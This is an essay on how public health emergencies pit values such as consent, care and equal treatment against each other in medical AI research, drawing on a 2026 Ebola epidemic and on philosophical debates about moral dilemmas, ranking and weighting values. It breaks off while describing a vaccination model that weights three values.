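# Competing values in public health emergencies and the legal limits on AI research

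## How emergencies set values against each other in AI research

In a public health emergency, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medicine may have to give up something they would normally protect, such as patients' consent. For example, a hospital team at the height of an epidemic could train a model to predict which newly admitted patients will need intensive care, and doctors could use the predictions to plan beds and move people sooner. Training the model requires the records of several thousand past patients, and nobody has time to ask each of them for permission. Some can't be asked because they have died, are sedated, or left no working phone number.

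Training a model on patient records without asking for consent may save lives, but it uses people's diagnoses and test results in a way they never agreed to, which affects their privacy and their right to decide for themselves. Asking for consent takes weeks, and the patients who can answer a consent form are mostly those who recovered well. A model trained only on their records would have the least data on the sickest people and on anyone the hospital finds hard to reach. Equal treatment can therefore be a reason for either choice.

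Several parties share the decision. The researchers propose the project, the hospital controls the records, and an ethics committee usually has to approve the research. Regulators and health ministries set the terms on which hospitals may share data. The patients often have no say in the decision.

### Leslie's position

David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote about choices of this kind early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Leslie (2020), in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, starts from a difficulty: modern societies share no fixed list of values that everyone would accept before an argument begins. So he works backwards from the known hazards of AI, such as harm from bad data and systems that repeat old patterns of discrimination. From these he arrives at four groups of values, which he had already set out in the UK government's guide to AI in the public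 sector:

- *Respect* the dignity of individuals. People should be able to make free and informed decisions about their own lives, have a say and keep a private life.
- *Connect* with each other sincerely, openly and inclusively. Technology should protect human contact, because trust depends on it.
- *Care* for the wellbeing of each and all. Developers should do no harm and put people's physical and mental safety first.
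- *Protect* justice, social values and the public interest. Developers should treat people equally and think about effects on distant people, future generations and the biosphere.

Leslie offers the list as a shared vocabulary, so that researchers, doctors and patients can at least name what they disagree about. He does not rank the four values. In the intensive care example, care is a reason to build the model, respect is a reason to ask first, and justice gives reasons on both sides.

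Leslie adds that an emergency puts this sort of deliberation under extreme pressure and can force trade-offs "between equally inviolable principles". A trade-off serves one value better and another worse, while an inviolable value forbids certain acts even when they would do more good overall. The phrase is close to a paradox, because a conflict between two inviolable values would leave no permissible option. Leslie does not resolve this problem. He says that there may be no "moral formula to determine such decisions in advance", and that projects must always obey human rights agreements and data protection law. He takes the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, as his model for data protection law, and he points to the Siracusa Principles, an expert text from 1984, for restrictions on rights.

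Leslie makes three claims in that passage, and each could be wrong even if the others are right. The first is that people should settle these conflicts through informed discussion that includes those affected. The second is that no rule fixed before a case arises can determine which value should take priority, or by how much. The third is that the law rules out some options, whatever people decide in the discussion.

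Leslie's claim about rules is the least secure as he states it. He hedges it with "may", and the lack of a universally accepted list of values does not show that no good rule exists, since people might reject a sound one. Even if a good rule did exist, discussion could still matter, because a hospital that applies a rule needs the public to accept it. The claim about procedure has a practical weakness, because discussion takes time and an emergency leaves little of it. The legal claim looks firmer, but the law Leslie cites permits proportionate restrictions of some rights. Someone has to judge what is proportionate, so courts may still have to do some of the weighing between values.

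Other ethicists and lawyers gave similar advice at the time, with a different emphasis. In *Digital tools against COVID-19*, Gasser, Ienca and colleagues (2020) tell decision-makers to settle their guiding principles and "red lines" at the start, and to work within established law without resorting to emergency measures. They also warn against treating legal compliance as a complete ethical assessment. Red lines set in advance exclude some options but leave the choice among the rest open.

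### What counts as an international emergency

"Emergency" has a legal meaning here. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, allow the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

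Before deciding whether to declare an emergency, the Director-General consults the state where the outbreak is happening and seeks the views of an Emergency Committee of experts. If the Director-General and the state cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must follow a set procedure with the committee before deciding. The regulations list what the Director-General must consider: the state's own information, a decision instrument in an annex, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, of spread and to international traffic. They don't assign weights to these factors, so the Director-General has to use judgement. WHO then issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding. A declaration does not suspend anyone's rights, and states must implement the regulations with full respect for dignity and human rights.

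Since 19 September 2025 the regulations have also contained a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It covers only communicable diseases, whereas an ordinary declaration could also follow, say, a chemical release that makes people ill across borders. The outbreak must already be an emergency of international concern and must meet four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
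- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving whole governments and societies.

Eleven states, including the United States and Germany, rejected the amendments that created this level, though several did so only until their parliaments could approve them.

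### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The current emergency is an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire strain. On 17 May 2026, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared it an emergency of international concern but found that it did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

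Tedros had little evidence. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri province, plus two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, with no apparent link to each other. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the counts showed, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this virus. Tedros did not wait for the Emergency Committee to meet. Anderson (2026) noted in *WHO*, a news report for Health Policy Watch, that this had never happened in the organisation's history. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

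By June the DRC had more than 1,000 confirmed cases. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) counts this as the country's 17th Ebola outbreak since 1976 and cites a US Centers for Disease Control model that projected at least 20,000 cases in a worst case without intervention. WHO's regularly updated bulletin, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), reported 8,728 confirmed cases by 6 October. By 2 December WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, with active transmission in 44 of the 69 affected health zones.

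The situation is better outside the DRC. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), a report from August, says that Uganda controlled its outbreak rapidly and had seen no new cases since 16 July. Kenya and Nigeria later had cases too, but WHO reported that by mid-November both had started the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. Tedros renewed the emergency on 18 November.

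The response places heavy demands on people who are not ill. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) recommends that affected states list every contact of a confirmed or probable case, check on each contact for 21 days and keep them from travelling abroad. It also recommends that states supply food, water and financial support so that people can comply with restrictions on their movement. For research, it recommends ethically approved trials, but also expedited ethics reviews and data sharing.

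Speed and care were still in conflict six months later. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that the committee wanted faster trials of vaccines and treatments, with high scientific, ethical and safety standards. The disease kills about half of its confirmed patients, so a slow review can lead to more deaths. A careless trial can also kill people, and it can lose the trust of communities that the response depends on. Some research has moved ahead. WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) announced that expert groups had recommended adding the first vaccines designed for this virus to a trial already under way in the DRC.

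### What AI projects do in an outbreak

Gasser and colleagues complained that people were framing the debate over digital tools as a simple choice between saving lives and respecting privacy. The stakes depend greatly on the kind of project.

Diagnosis and prognosis models use scans, test results or symptoms to estimate whether a person has the disease or how severe it will become. They need individual medical records, so the conflict over consent is sharpest here. They also put equal treatment at risk. Leslie describes a commercial tool in US healthcare that estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their care. Black patients tended to have lower costs for the same illness, so they were far sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Haste increases such dangers, and reviewers found a high risk of bias in the early Covid-19 models.

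Forecasting models predict where an outbreak will spread next and how fast. Many use data on crowd movement, which Gasser and colleagues consider less invasive than tracking individual phones, though more detailed data make it easier to re-identify people. Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* (2026) describes how researchers used population movement data to analyse the early stages of the present epidemic. Sandle writes in *Human movement emerges as key predictor of Bundibugyo Ebola spread* (2026) that anonymised phone data might give health teams more time to move laboratories and clinical care into the path of an outbreak.

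Outbreak detection systems search reports and other data for early signs of an unusual disease. Leslie credits one of them, from the Canadian company BlueDot, with warning of the coronavirus outbreak nearly two weeks before WHO announced it. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's Africa office says that epidemic intelligence has cut detection time from seven days to two. Such systems still depend on what clinics and laboratories find. WHO officials told Anderson that the 2026 epidemic had probably begun a couple of months before anyone recognised it. The usual test kits, designed for the Zaire strain, missed the virus, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the one laboratory in the country that could identify it. Openness often conflicts with national interest here, since a government that reports an outbreak promptly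 may face trade and travel restrictions as a result.

In drug discovery, researchers use AI to predict the shapes of viral proteins or to search the medical literature for existing drugs that might work. This uses little personal data at first. Harder questions arise when a candidate drug reaches human trials and when someone sets its price. Leslie notes that scientists in poorer countries may share valuable data, only for their countries to be shut out of the costly treatments that follow.

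Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person may have infected. Contact-tracing apps record close encounters and warn people who were near someone with the disease. Quarantine apps check a person's location to enforce quarantine, and Gasser and colleagues think that compulsory ones raise the most severe questions about justified coercion.

### Who holds the data in a contact-tracing app

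In both main designs, phones that come near each other exchange coded tokens over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and store the tokens they receive. The designs differ in what happens when somebody falls ill.

In a centralised app, such as Singapore's TraceTogether, the health authority issues the tokens and keeps a database of users' phone numbers. A user who tests positive hands over the stored tokens, as the law requires in Singapore. The authority decodes them on its central server and learns who met whom, and a human contact tracer gets in touch with the people who were nearby.

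In a decentralised app, the infected user uploads an anonymised contact history to a server. Every other phone periodically checks the server for a match, calculates its owner's risk and shows a warning if the risk is high enough. The authority confirms the diagnosis but never receives a list of names.

Supporters of the decentralised design want no central store of data that a government or company could abuse. Their worry has some basis, since Gasser and colleagues cite a newspaper investigation which found that China's Health Code app appeared to share information with the police. Leslie still has doubts about removing people from contact tracing. A Bluetooth signal can pass through a thin wall, so an app may log a contact that never happened, and it may miss a short meeting in an unventilated room that a trained tracer would count. He also thinks that an unexplained alert on a phone reduces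 trust in the health service, while a conversation might build it. His argument is strongest where there are enough tracers to make the calls.

Neither design does much to help people without a suitable phone. Two-thirds of the world's population had no smartphone in 2019, according to Gasser and colleagues. In the DRC, health workers have lately been following up between 79 and 84 per cent of Ebola contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent. WHO lists poor mobile network coverage among the obstacles there, along with insecurity, displacement and fear.

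## Can a moral rule settle such conflicts in advance?

Taken literally, Leslie's phrase "equally inviolable principles" means that a hospital forced to choose between saving patients and asking for their consent does wrong either way. No rule made in advance could give the right answer, because there would be none. Whether a rule can settle such conflicts therefore depends largely on whether they are real, or whether one of the two duties always turns out to be weaker or narrower than it first looked.

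### How two duties produce a contradiction

Philosophers call a situation of this kind a moral dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, someone faces a moral dilemma when they ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. The last condition excludes easy cases, such as Plato's example of a man whose friend lends him a weapon and then goes mad. The man owes his friend the weapon, but protecting people from harm clearly comes first.

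Bernard Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical consistency", collected in *Problems of the Self*, shows how a dilemma leads to a contradiction. The argument relies on two principles that most people accept without noticing. One is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The other, which Williams calls agglomeration, is that someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both.

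In the hospital example, let A stand for "have the model ready before the intensive care beds run out" and B for "use no patient's record until that patient has agreed". O means "the hospital ought to" and C means "the hospital can".

1. O(A)
2. O(B)
3. Not C(A and B)
4. O(A and B), from lines 1 and 2, because duties combine
5. Not O(A and B), from line 3, because "ought" implies "can"

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore deny that the hospital really has both duties.

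A different pair of principles leads to the same trouble. Suppose a duty to do something carries with it a duty to do whatever that brings about. Surely, too, the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. If the hospital leaves the records alone, as it ought to, it will not have the model in time. By the first principle, then, it ought not to have the model ready, but it also ought to have it ready, which the second principle rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these principles as harder to give up than Williams's pair, though most of the debate has concerned his. Williams distrusted this version because he thought that the step from a duty to its consequences was logically shaky and that setting "ought" against "ought not" hides the source of the conflict. The hospital's two duties are compatible in themselves and clash only because the epidemic leaves no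 time to meet both.

### Which step to give up

Williams rejects agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. He points out that many other judgements about actions don't combine in this way. Tom may want to marry Susan and also want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Similarly, a person in a moral conflict thinks he ought to do each thing without ever thinking he ought to do both.

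Williams's deeper reason concerns what happens after the decision. When someone discovers that two of his beliefs conflict, he drops one and nothing of it remains. But a duty he could not meet tends to persist, as regret or as a wish to make amends to the people he let down. Williams takes this as a sign that the duty was real. His opponents reply that people can feel regret without having done wrong. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic will feel terrible about the pain, but has still done the right thing. The opponents seem to be right that regret alone cannot prove a dilemma, since we must already know whether the person did wrong before we can call the feeling guilt.

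Dropping agglomeration altogether would block some ordinary moral reasoning, as Beirlaen (2011) shows in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* with the example of a pacifist called Smith. By law, Smith ought either to fight or to perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. The natural conclusion is that he ought to perform alternative service, but reaching it requires combining the two duties. Beirlaen therefore lets duties combine only when the person can fulfil both. This allows the conclusion about Smith but blocks line 4 in the hospital case.

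Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, also holds that both duties still bind when they conflict. In a 1980 paper, she answered the charge that only an inconsistent moral code could produce dilemmas. She defines a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them. She accepts that "ought" implies "can" for each duty separately but denies that it does for both together. In her example, as described by Greenspan (1983), a doctor ought to save each of two patients who need him equally but cannot save both. Marcus adds a second-order principle, a rule about the other rules, which directs people to avoid situations where their duties conflict.

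This advice is useful to hospitals because they will face the conflict less often if they ask every patient on admission, in ordinary times, whether researchers may use their records in an epidemic. But it does not help a hospital that never asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection using the example of a defence lawyer, who must keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. She could do both if clients never lied under oath, but that does not help her when one does.

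A few philosophers reject "ought implies can" instead, and accept that people sometimes have duties they cannot fulfil. Kant and his followers deny that line 1 and line 2 are both true. Kant held that when two grounds for duty conflict, only the stronger one creates a duty, so duties themselves never conflict. Alan Donagan, a twentieth-century philosopher in this tradition, held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions, which explain the apparent exceptions. On his view, the hospital has misread one of its rules. Perhaps the duty to save patients only ever covered saving them by permissible means, or perhaps the rule about consent never covered an epidemic. Donagan's view implies that one of these is true, but somebody still has to work out which.

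Literal dilemmas may also be rarer than Leslie's phrase suggests. People who face only prohibitions on acting can usually obey all of them by doing nothing. So the hospital's two principles would be equally inviolable only if letting a patient die were as absolutely wrong as using a record without consent. Hospitals do not treat letting a patient die as absolutely wrong, since they let some patients die who could have been saved with unlimited money and staff.

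Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that breaking them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. She thinks two such requirements can conflict, creating a real dilemma. Such a conflict is plausible for Marcus's doctor, but less plausible for a researcher using old blood results.

Leslie's phrase is easier to defend if "inviolable" means only "very weighty", so that neither duty obviously outranks the other. There may then be a right answer for the hospital, but it is unclear whether anyone can write a rule in advance that gives that answer.

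### The case against a formula

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, gave the classic reason for doubt in *The Right and the Good* (1930). People have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and each binds them unless a weightier one opposes it. No fixed ranking of these duties is credible, because preventing harm matters more than returning a madman's weapon, but a solemn promise can matter more than sparing somebody a mild inconvenience. Ross's examples count against rules like "privacy always beats rescue". They still allow a rule with conditions, such as "rescue beats privacy when the benefit is large and the records carry no names". Ross also believed that each case has one right act, although people have to judge which it is.

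Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued for value pluralism, most famously in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He held that liberty, equality and the other great human goals are separate goods that can conflict, and that no society could fully realise them all. If Berlin is right, even the best decision about the records involves a real loss. Pluralism still leaves room for ranking these goods, because a person can recognise several basic values and consistently hold that one of them takes priority.

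A ranking becomes doubtful if the values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for measuring them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and a simple test supports it. Suppose an ethics committee compares using the records now with waiting three weeks for consent, and finds neither plan better. If the plans were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as finishing a day sooner, would make it the better plan. But the committee may well still find neither better, in which case the plans were not equal to begin with. Raz concludes that such options are incomparable.

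In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) rejects that conclusion, which depends on the assumption that two things can compare in only three ways: one is better, or worse, or they are equally good. She proposes a fourth, which she calls being "on a par". In one of her examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but calling them exactly equal also sounds wrong.

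To show that such pairs are comparable, she starts with an artist who is plainly worse than Mozart and imagines him improving by small steps until he reaches Michelangelo's level. She argues that no single small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to matter until the heap is gone. Other philosophers say that in a hard case one option is better, or the two are equal, but people can't tell.

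The dispute matters to the committee because Chang, like many philosophers, thinks that people can justify a choice only between comparable options. If the two plans are on a par, the committee can still justify choosing one. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, she also argues that intervals on a numerical scale cannot represent such options. If she is right, a formula that scores each plan, even with a range of scores, and picks the higher would misdescribe the values.

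Raz's and Chang's views both still allow some rules, however. If two plans are on a par, the committee may choose either, and it may decide months earlier which one it will choose in such cases. It could defend its rule as a reasonable policy, but it could not claim to have discovered the correct ranking.

Particularists go further than Ross. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, argues that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one situation and be irrelevant, or even count against it, in another. A patient's agreement is normally a reason to use the record, but it is hardly a reason at all if the patient agreed because a nurse implied that treatment depended on it. Williams had some sympathy with this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture.

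If Dancy is right, any rule short enough to write down will give the wrong answer in some cases, but it might still err less often than exhausted doctors judging case by case. Particularism is a theory about what makes acts right, so it can't settle by itself whether a hospital does better with a rule. That is partly a question of fact, and particularists have done little to answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* remark that few moral philosophers have shown less interest in particular practical issues than they have.

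### What "no formula" could mean

Leslie's statement that there may be no moral formula could mean three different things:

- No correct formula exists.
- A correct formula may exist, but nobody can justify it to everyone it affects.
- People could justify a formula, but nobody could apply it in time.

If Dancy's argument succeeds, it supports the claim that no correct formula exists. Raz's argument supports this claim for formulas meant to measure which option is better, and Ross's supports it only for simple rankings.

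Leslie's starting point, that modern societies share no fixed list of values, concerns how values are justified. Even people who accept the same values may disagree about how to combine them. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* observes that most Western countries embrace both equality and utility. The British Medical Association's 2020 emergency guidance had the same two aims. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* reports that the guidance asked doctors to move towards "the utilitarian objective of equitable concern for all" while still treating each patient as someone who matters in their own right. That instruction does not tell a doctor which aim to put first when the two conflict.

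Still, requiring that a rule be justified to everyone would rule out most laws as well. Hospitals follow many rules that some patients reject, and adopting a rule through a fair procedure may be enough to justify it.

When time is short, rules usually help, because a doctor can follow one faster than she can deliberate. Lack of information is a bigger problem, because people in an emergency may not have the facts they need to apply a rule. For example, a committee could agree to use the records whenever that would save at least ten lives, but nobody may know whether the model will save ten lives or none.

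### Utilitarianism in a pandemic

A strong argument for such a rule is that a moral theory fails at its main job, guiding people, if it gives them conflicting instructions. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) states that a consistent theory must not generate conflicting directives even in principle. John Stuart Mill thought that to meet this requirement, morality needs either one fundamental principle or a settled order of precedence among several.

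Utilitarians choose a single principle: people should do whatever they expect to produce the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, worked out what this would mean for Covid-19. They do not argue for a purely utilitarian policy, but they want societies that depart from it to know the harm this does, since someone usually suffers or dies unnecessarily.

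They answer the complaint about speed with an idea from the philosopher Richard Hare, who divided moral thinking into two levels. When people have time and know the facts, they should work out which act would do the most good. When they are rushed, they should follow rules of thumb they chose earlier because those rules tend to have good results. If one patient has a 90 per cent chance of recovering on a ventilator and another has a 10 per cent chance, doctors who always treat patients like the first will save nine out of every ten people treated instead of one. If one patient needs the ventilator for four weeks and four others need it for a week each, doctors can save four people instead of one.

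Savulescu and colleagues combine such rules into an algorithm for rationing ventilators. Doctors first consider the chance of survival and the length of treatment. They consider how long and how well patients would live afterwards only if there are still too few ventilators.

They are more cautious about lockdowns, where they fear that a quick rule could go badly wrong because the facts were too uncertain. They cite an estimate that a large American stimulus package would cost between $75,000 and $650,000 for each year of healthy life it might save. Health economists in the United States often take about $100,000 as the upper limit for a worthwhile treatment. Savulescu and colleagues think such measures were unlikely to be cost-effective by that standard, though the bottom of the range falls below the limit. When estimates differ by a factor of almost nine, even a single measure of rightness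 can give different answers depending on which estimate is used.

The same happens with the hospital records. Suppose the model would save two lives a week if it works, and asking for consent takes three weeks. Waiting would then mean six deaths that a working model could have prevented. A utilitarian multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so if the model has a one in ten chance of working, the expected loss from waiting is 0.6 lives. The committee has to weigh this loss against the harm that a leak would do and the harm to people who stay away from hospital once they hear how it treats records. The utilitarian answer is to go ahead if the model is promising and security is good, but it may be to wait if the model was built hastily, like many of the early ones for Covid-19.

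The utilitarian view has the advantage of counting the harm done by delay. Savulescu and colleagues treat failing to adopt a good policy as equivalent to adopting a bad one with the same result, so an ethics committee cannot assume that delay is the safe choice. It has to give patients who die during three weeks of paperwork as much weight as patients whose privacy suffers.

But privacy and consent count only through their effects on well-being. Savulescu and colleagues say that a utilitarian would favour a more coercive contact-tracing app if it worked better than a voluntary one. They assume a broad idea of well-being, in which surveillance can harm people who never notice it. This gives the hospital's patients some protection, but not a veto. Many people also object that utilitarians add up benefits across separate people as if they all belonged to one person, so a tiny gain to each of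 a million people could outweigh someone's life. Savulescu and colleagues suggest comparing only similar goods, for instance by counting only lives that doctors can extend by at least a year. That would avoid the worst results in triage, but it doesn't help with the records, where the committee has to compare lives with privacy.

### Strict rankings

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, took the other option Mill described and ranked his principles. He admired how directly utilitarians face the problem of priority. In his own theory, equal basic liberties come first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off third. The ordering is "lexical", like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. So no gain in wealth can justify an unequal loss of basic liberty.

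Rawls meant this for the basic institutions of a society in reasonably favourable conditions, so its poor fit with an overrun hospital is no criticism of him. The hospital case does show what any strict ranking would require. If consent comes first, the committee must refuse to release the records even if the model would save thousands of people and no patient would ever notice. If saving lives comes first, it must hand over the records, with names and addresses, for any improvement in survival, however small. Privacy would matter only when the options were equally good for survival, which almost never happens. Ross's objection is strongest here, because both results seem wrong and each follows directly from the ranking.

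Ranking duties also cannot help when both come from the same rule. Marcus's doctor has a duty to save life but can save only one of two patients, and ranking that duty above others does not tell him which. Philosophers who deny that real dilemmas exist answer that his duty is to save one or the other, so he does no wrong whichever he picks. That seems the natural description, and a rule can easily include it, for example by requiring doctors to draw lots when patients' claims are equal.

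### Thresholds and the charge of arbitrariness

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good overall. Threshold deontologists agree, but add that the prohibition gives way once enough is at stake. They want a rule that is firm in ordinary times but doesn't require them to let a city die. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, one of the view's best-known defenders, would forbid torturing an innocent person to save a few lives but permit it to prevent a great catastrophe.

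In the hospital case, the committee could forbid using records without consent unless the model would prevent at least, say, fifty deaths. A small convenience for researchers would never justify using them, but a major epidemic might. This is close to what many people think about medical privacy. On this view, neither of Leslie's principles is strictly inviolable, because each can be overridden when enough is at stake, so the hospital can still have a permissible option when they conflict.

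The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has pressed the obvious objection that any threshold is arbitrary. If fifty deaths are enough, why not forty-nine? One extra patient at risk would turn a forbidden act into a permitted one, although nothing about the people in the records has changed. Defenders have several replies:

- Many real boundaries are vague. No single hair makes the difference between a bald man and one with thin hair, but some men are certainly bald. Five deaths may be clearly too few and five thousand clearly enough, even if nobody can locate the point between them.
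- Where people need an exact number they can choose one, as legislators do with speed limits. The choice within a reasonable range is arbitrary, but the range has reasons behind it.
- The threshold can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. It should be lower for coded blood results than for psychiatric notes with names on them.

These replies answer the complaint about precision fairly well. Utilitarians can't consistently make that complaint anyway, because their own rules can also be imprecise. For example, Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a health system under severe pressure might ventilate only patients whom doctors expect to live at least five more years with a normal quality of life, but they say the exact line would depend on supply and demand.

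The deeper side of Alexander's objection is that if forty-nine deaths count for nothing against the prohibition, it is strange that one more should defeat it. A defender of the threshold can reply that every death counts from the beginning, but the prohibition outweighs them until the fiftieth. The threshold is then the point where the two weights balance, and someone who thinks that lives and consent have no common scale will ask where the weights came from. Courts face a related question when they decide whether a restriction of a right is proportionate.

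The committee would also have to estimate the number of deaths before it had tested the model. That estimate would probably come from the researchers, who want permission to build the model. Fixing a threshold in advance prevents people from changing it under pressure, but they can still adjust the estimate.

### Specification and Wang's four pathways

Henry Richardson, an American philosopher, proposed in 1990 that people could often stop weighing norms against each other and instead state more exactly what each one requires. He called this specification, or "qualitatively tailoring our norms to cases". A hospital might begin with "Do not use patients' records without consent" and refine this to "Do not use records that identify a patient, for a purpose the patient could not have expected, without consent". The refined norm still serves the original's purpose of protecting people from exposure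 and surprises. If the hospital removes the names and has always told patients that it studies records to improve care, the project no longer breaks the norm, and the committee has nothing to weigh.

Wang (2025), in *On value compatibility*, lists specification first among four ways to reduce conflict in rules for allocating scarce treatment. Wang objects to points systems and weighted lotteries because their numbers look arbitrary and nobody has identified a single "covering value" to serve as the common measure. Wang intends the four ways to supplement weighing without replacing it entirely.

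Wang recommends specifying equality as equal opportunity to receive care without discrimination, because this meaning is compatible with treating people differently when their needs differ. Equality can also mean equal health for everyone, but that conflicts with giving priority to the worst off, since medicine cannot make some very ill people as healthy as others.

People can sometimes incorporate several values into one larger principle. In an example Wang borrows from Richardson, research on human subjects is wrong unless it adequately satisfies the principles of autonomy, beneficence and justice. A project must satisfy all three, so doing well on one does not make up for failing another.

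A policy becomes more compelling when several values support it. Vaccinating health workers early prevents deaths, keeps hospitals running and gives something back to people who took risks for others. Wang also counts multiplier effects as a way values reinforce each other, and cites the Second World War, when scarce penicillin went to soldiers with venereal disease ahead of those with battle wounds because this returned more men to the front.

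*Seeking scientific evidence.* Facts cannot determine which value matters most, but they can show that the same policy serves two values. Wang cites a Covid-19 simulation in which infection killed 11.6 per cent of 73-year-olds and 0.1 per cent of 20-year-olds. Vaccinating the older group first saved more lives and also more years of life, although vaccinating the young first might seem to save more years.

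Evidence is the most convincing of the four because it can remove a practical conflict. The hospital could train one model on the records of patients who have agreed and another, under strict supervision, on a small sample of all patients, then compare their predictions. If the first works as well for the sickest patients, the committee has no reason to override anyone's consent. But the result would hold only for that disease and those records. In Wang's example of a pandemic that mostly killed young adults, saving lives and saving years of life would again lead to the same policy, but it would favour the young. With less extreme death rates, the two aims could conflict.

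Reinforcement works where values already agree, so it helps the committee least when values conflict, which is when the committee most needs help. In the argument about the records, care and equal treatment both support including patients who are too ill to answer a consent form, but the patients' claim to decide for themselves still counts against it. The penicillin example is also an odd one for a method that Wang contrasts with adding up benefits, because the army did add up a benefit, the number of soldiers fit to fight, and wounded men went without the drug.

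Specification and incorporation mostly move the judgement to a different step. Someone has to decide that "equality" will mean equal opportunity to receive care, and choosing that meaning because it fits the other values settles the conflict by definition. In Richardson's research principle, the whole difficulty lies in the word "adequately", because a committee that asks how much autonomy is adequate when lives are at stake is still weighing autonomy against saving lives.

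A change of terms can even hide the judgement. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes how British doctors judged patients' "frailty" instead of setting age limits for ventilators, which many people thought unlawful. Frailty stood in for the chance of survival and the length and quality of life, so the doctors were still weighing much the same considerations under a more acceptable name.

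Relocating a judgement can still improve it, because a committee that specifies its norms before an epidemic can consult patients, publish its reasons and correct its mistakes, none of which doctors on a night shift can do. The committee's advance formula settles the cases the committee foresaw and leaves the others to judgement. Neither Ross nor Chang gives a reason why such a rule must fail, and Dancy shows only that it will sometimes need an exception. Wang accepts that some conflicts, including decisions about who lives and who dies, may remain irresolvable in principle, and asks only for a defensible way to act.

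Williams would add that even a well-made rule doesn't cancel what the hospital owes to the people it decides against. He criticised Hare for suggesting that someone who has revised his principles after a conflict can face the same situation again without qualms. Even if the committee was right to use the records, the patients who never had a chance to refuse can fairly expect the hospital to tell them what it did and why. They can also expect it to let those who object withdraw their records from the next model.

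## What mathematical models show when values are given weights

Before an outbreak, a committee that has agreed on its values can give each one a numerical weight and use a simulated epidemic to see which policy scores best. Raz and Chang would doubt that such weights measure anything real, but even a doubter can learn from the simulation how much the decision depends on the weights.

### A vaccination model with three values

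Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, simulated vaccination against Covid-19 in a city like Melbourne, with 4,395,000 people under 70 and 605,000 aged 70 or over. Before the virus arrives, a planner chooses what share of each group to vaccinate. The simulated epidemic then runs for 500 days, as people move from susceptible to infectious to immune. At the start, each case infects 3.4 others on average. The vaccine completely protects 53 per cent of the people who receive it. The rest can still catch the virus, but the vaccine cuts their time in hospital by 63 per cent.

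Older people spend about 31 times as many days in hospital per infection, on average, as younger people. But vaccination leads to three times as many hospital days for a younger person as for an older one, mainly because the vaccine occasionally causes heart inflammation in men under 30.

The planner wants the policy with the lowest "loss", a score that combines three kinds of bad outcome:

L = (1 − w_EI − w_EV) × L*_CB + w_EI × L*_EI + w_EV × L*_EV

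- L*_CB is total illness: all the days that people in both groups spend in hospital, whether from infection or from vaccine side effects.
- L*_EI is inequality in the burden of infection. For each group, the model compares the hospital days that infection causes with the days the group would have if the whole city shared them equally per head, then adds the two gaps.
- L*_EV is the same measure for vaccine side effects.
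- w_EI and w_EV are the weights on the two kinds of equality. Each lies between 0 and 1, they add up to no more than 1, and total illness gets whatever weight is left.

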